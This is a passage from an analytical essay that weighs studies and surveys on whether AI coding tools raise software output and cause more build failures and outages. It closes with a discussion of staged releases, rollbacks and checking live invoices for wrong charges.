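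DORA and Faros also disagree about which organisations are at risk. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that AI often reduces stability "if your foundation isn't solid". Faros found no evidence that organisations with strong engineering before AI avoided the decline in quality. Faros has an interest in reporting a problem that its tools can measure, but DORA's more reassuring view relies on what people reported about their own organisations.

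### Broken builds at CircleCI

CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for software teams. Its report *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers 28.7 million of these runs, called workflows, from September 2025. On the main branch, the shared version of the code that companies usually release from, 70.8% of workflows succeeded. This was the lowest rate in more than five years and below the 90% that CircleCI recommends. The typical team took 72 minutes to recover from a failed workflow on any branch, 13% longer than a year earlier.

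CircleCI concludes that AI-assisted code breaks more often, but its data also include code written without AI. A failed workflow usually means that an automated check stopped a change before it reached customers, not that there was an outage. A lower success rate could therefore come from worse code, stricter tests or tests that fail at random.

CircleCI found that the rate had risen to 76.7% in the second quarter of 2026, still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. In October, the company's newsletter reported that success rates had recovered from their low and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner (Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*). Companies are unlikely to have used less AI in 2026 than in 2025, so the amount of AI-written code can't be the whole explanation for the low.

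CircleCI's headline figure, a 59% rise in average throughput, has a different weakness because it counts every workflow, including those on feature branches, where developers work on changes they haven't merged yet. For the median team, activity rose by 15% on feature branches and fell by 7% on the main branch. Bowley argues in *More code, less delivery* that only the main branch gives a meaningful measure of throughput. CircleCI's report, *The new reality of software delivery* (2026), ends by advertising the company's own remedy for the bottleneck and names the consultancy Thoughtworks as its sponsor.

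### How much of the extra code reaches users?

Two groups of economists have studied this with better comparisons. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers in the same year were using AI without the researchers' knowledge. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

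| Activity per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So an increase of 180% in commits became an increase of 30% in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review it. In a simple version of their model, with equal weight on each:

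output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Code, human effort and output all start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output can't exceed 1.26.

Releases are an imperfect measure, since one release can contain a single repair or a year's work. The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for applications, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new applications rose overall, but total use of them in their first three months didn't grow in any of the four marketplaces. The new applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study doesn't measure defects directly, and it leaves out software that companies build for their own use.

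*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) is a different study, which received news coverage in October 2026, including Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). Chen and Stratton used records from Jellyfish, another company that measures engineering teams. Their August version covers 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI at different times with each other and with firms that hadn't adopted it.

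After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by tasks and epics completed in project-tracking software, showed no statistically significant increase, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that a November update extends the data to August 2026.

Faros reported that developers finished 66.2% more epics, which is very different from what Chen and Stratton found. Chen and Stratton included developers who hardly used the tools in their averages, which would lower their estimate. But they also accounted for changes that would have happened without AI, so their estimate is a more convincing measure of how adoption affects a whole firm.

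At the company that set out to double its output, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes than before. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviews took longer, contained more comments and led to revisions more often. Perhaps firms that keep up their checks gain little extra software, while firms that relax them gain more but discover later the problems they let through, though neither study tested this.

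### Surveys that link outages to AI

In October 2026, several news sites reported that AI code was causing outages. The most striking number came from a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools. In that survey, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker (2026), *AI code causes real world production outages*). The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The respondents were 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software.

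These are leaders' opinions about their own companies, and "linked to" is a looser description than "caused by". One incident is also enough for a company to be counted, and large companies are likely to have one even if AI code rarely fails. Suppose each company merges 30,000 AI-written changes in six months and one in 18,000 causes an incident. About 81% of the companies would have at least one. The survey has no matching figure for incidents linked to human-written code.

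LocalStack, which sells environments for testing cloud software, also published a survey that month. *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 54% of respondents said they encountered more bugs in AI-generated code. But 65% said their teams were producing at least twice as much code as before, so some may have meant more bugs in total rather than a higher rate of bugs. Developers were more worried about bugs than managers were, and Undo's survey included only leaders.

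In LocalStack's survey, 97% of respondents reported production failures that staging environments (test copies of the live system) can't reliably catch. Their examples include network faults, limits on computing resources and wrong access permissions. These failures can happen whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

As AI writes more of a company's code, it will be involved in more of the company's outages even if its code is no worse. If AI wrote 90% of the changes and they were no riskier than human ones, it would still cause 90% of the outages. To show that AI made outages more likely, the company would have to compare the failure rates of AI and human changes of similar size and risk.

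The timing of an outage can also mislead. Suppose the shop's payments stop working an hour after it releases an agent's change. The shop restores the previous version, but payments still fail because a security certificate at the bank expired that morning. If payments had recovered, the shop would have had good evidence that the change caused the outage, but it would still need to find out why its tests didn't detect the fault.

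### Checking software after release

A company can keep testing after release, using real customers' orders. In a staged release, it gives the new version to a small share of customers, perhaps 1%, and monitors both versions for errors, slow responses and abandoned purchases. If the new version does worse, the company rolls back, returning everyone to the old one; otherwise, it extends the release to more customers. Because the company judges the new version against the old version's results on the same day, nobody has to write an expected value for each order.

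This catches faults that depend on live conditions, such as the permissions and resource limits in LocalStack's survey. It has also become more important as companies merge more code. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity after its monthly merged changes more than doubled.

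A small first stage limits the damage but makes rare faults hard to see. Suppose the shop gets 100,000 orders a day and 0.5% of payments normally fail. A 1% stage covers 1,000 orders a day, of which about five would fail anyway.

| Fault in the new version | Failed payments in a day at 1% | Failed payments in a day at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 5 | About 500 |
| Breaks an extra 5% of payments | About 55 | About 5,500 |
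| Breaks an extra 0.1% of payments | About 6 | About 600 |

The large fault is obvious on the first day. The small fault adds about one failure to the usual five, which could easily be chance. Once every customer is on the new version, it adds about 100 failures to the usual 500. That is too many to be chance, but by then the fault affects everyone. The shop could instead keep the new version at 10% of customers for ten days, which would collect as many orders as one day with all customers on it, but releases would be slower and the shop would have to maintain two versions.

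A wrong invoice may never trigger an alarm. When the faulty discount function from the first section overcharges a customer by $10, the payment goes through and the monitoring system records a successful sale. If 1% of orders are $10 too high, the average charge rises by ten cents, too little to stand out from normal daily variation. Customers may complain about an overcharge, but they probably won't report an undercharge.

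An alarm on the average charge could also go off when nothing is wrong. If the shop fixes a bug that had been undercharging customers, the average rises, and an automatic rollback would bring the bug back.

To catch wrong amounts, the shop has to check the amounts themselves. A program can check every live invoice against a rule such as "debits equal credits". Someone who knows the pricing policy can recalculate a random sample of invoices to check rules that only the company can supply. If 1% of invoices are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong invoice, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

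The delay matters because a rollback restores the program but doesn't undo what the program has already done. If the shop discovers the overcharge after a month, it still has to find the affected customers, correct their invoices and return the money. By then, agents may have built other features on the faulty calculation, and rolling back to last month's version would remove those too.
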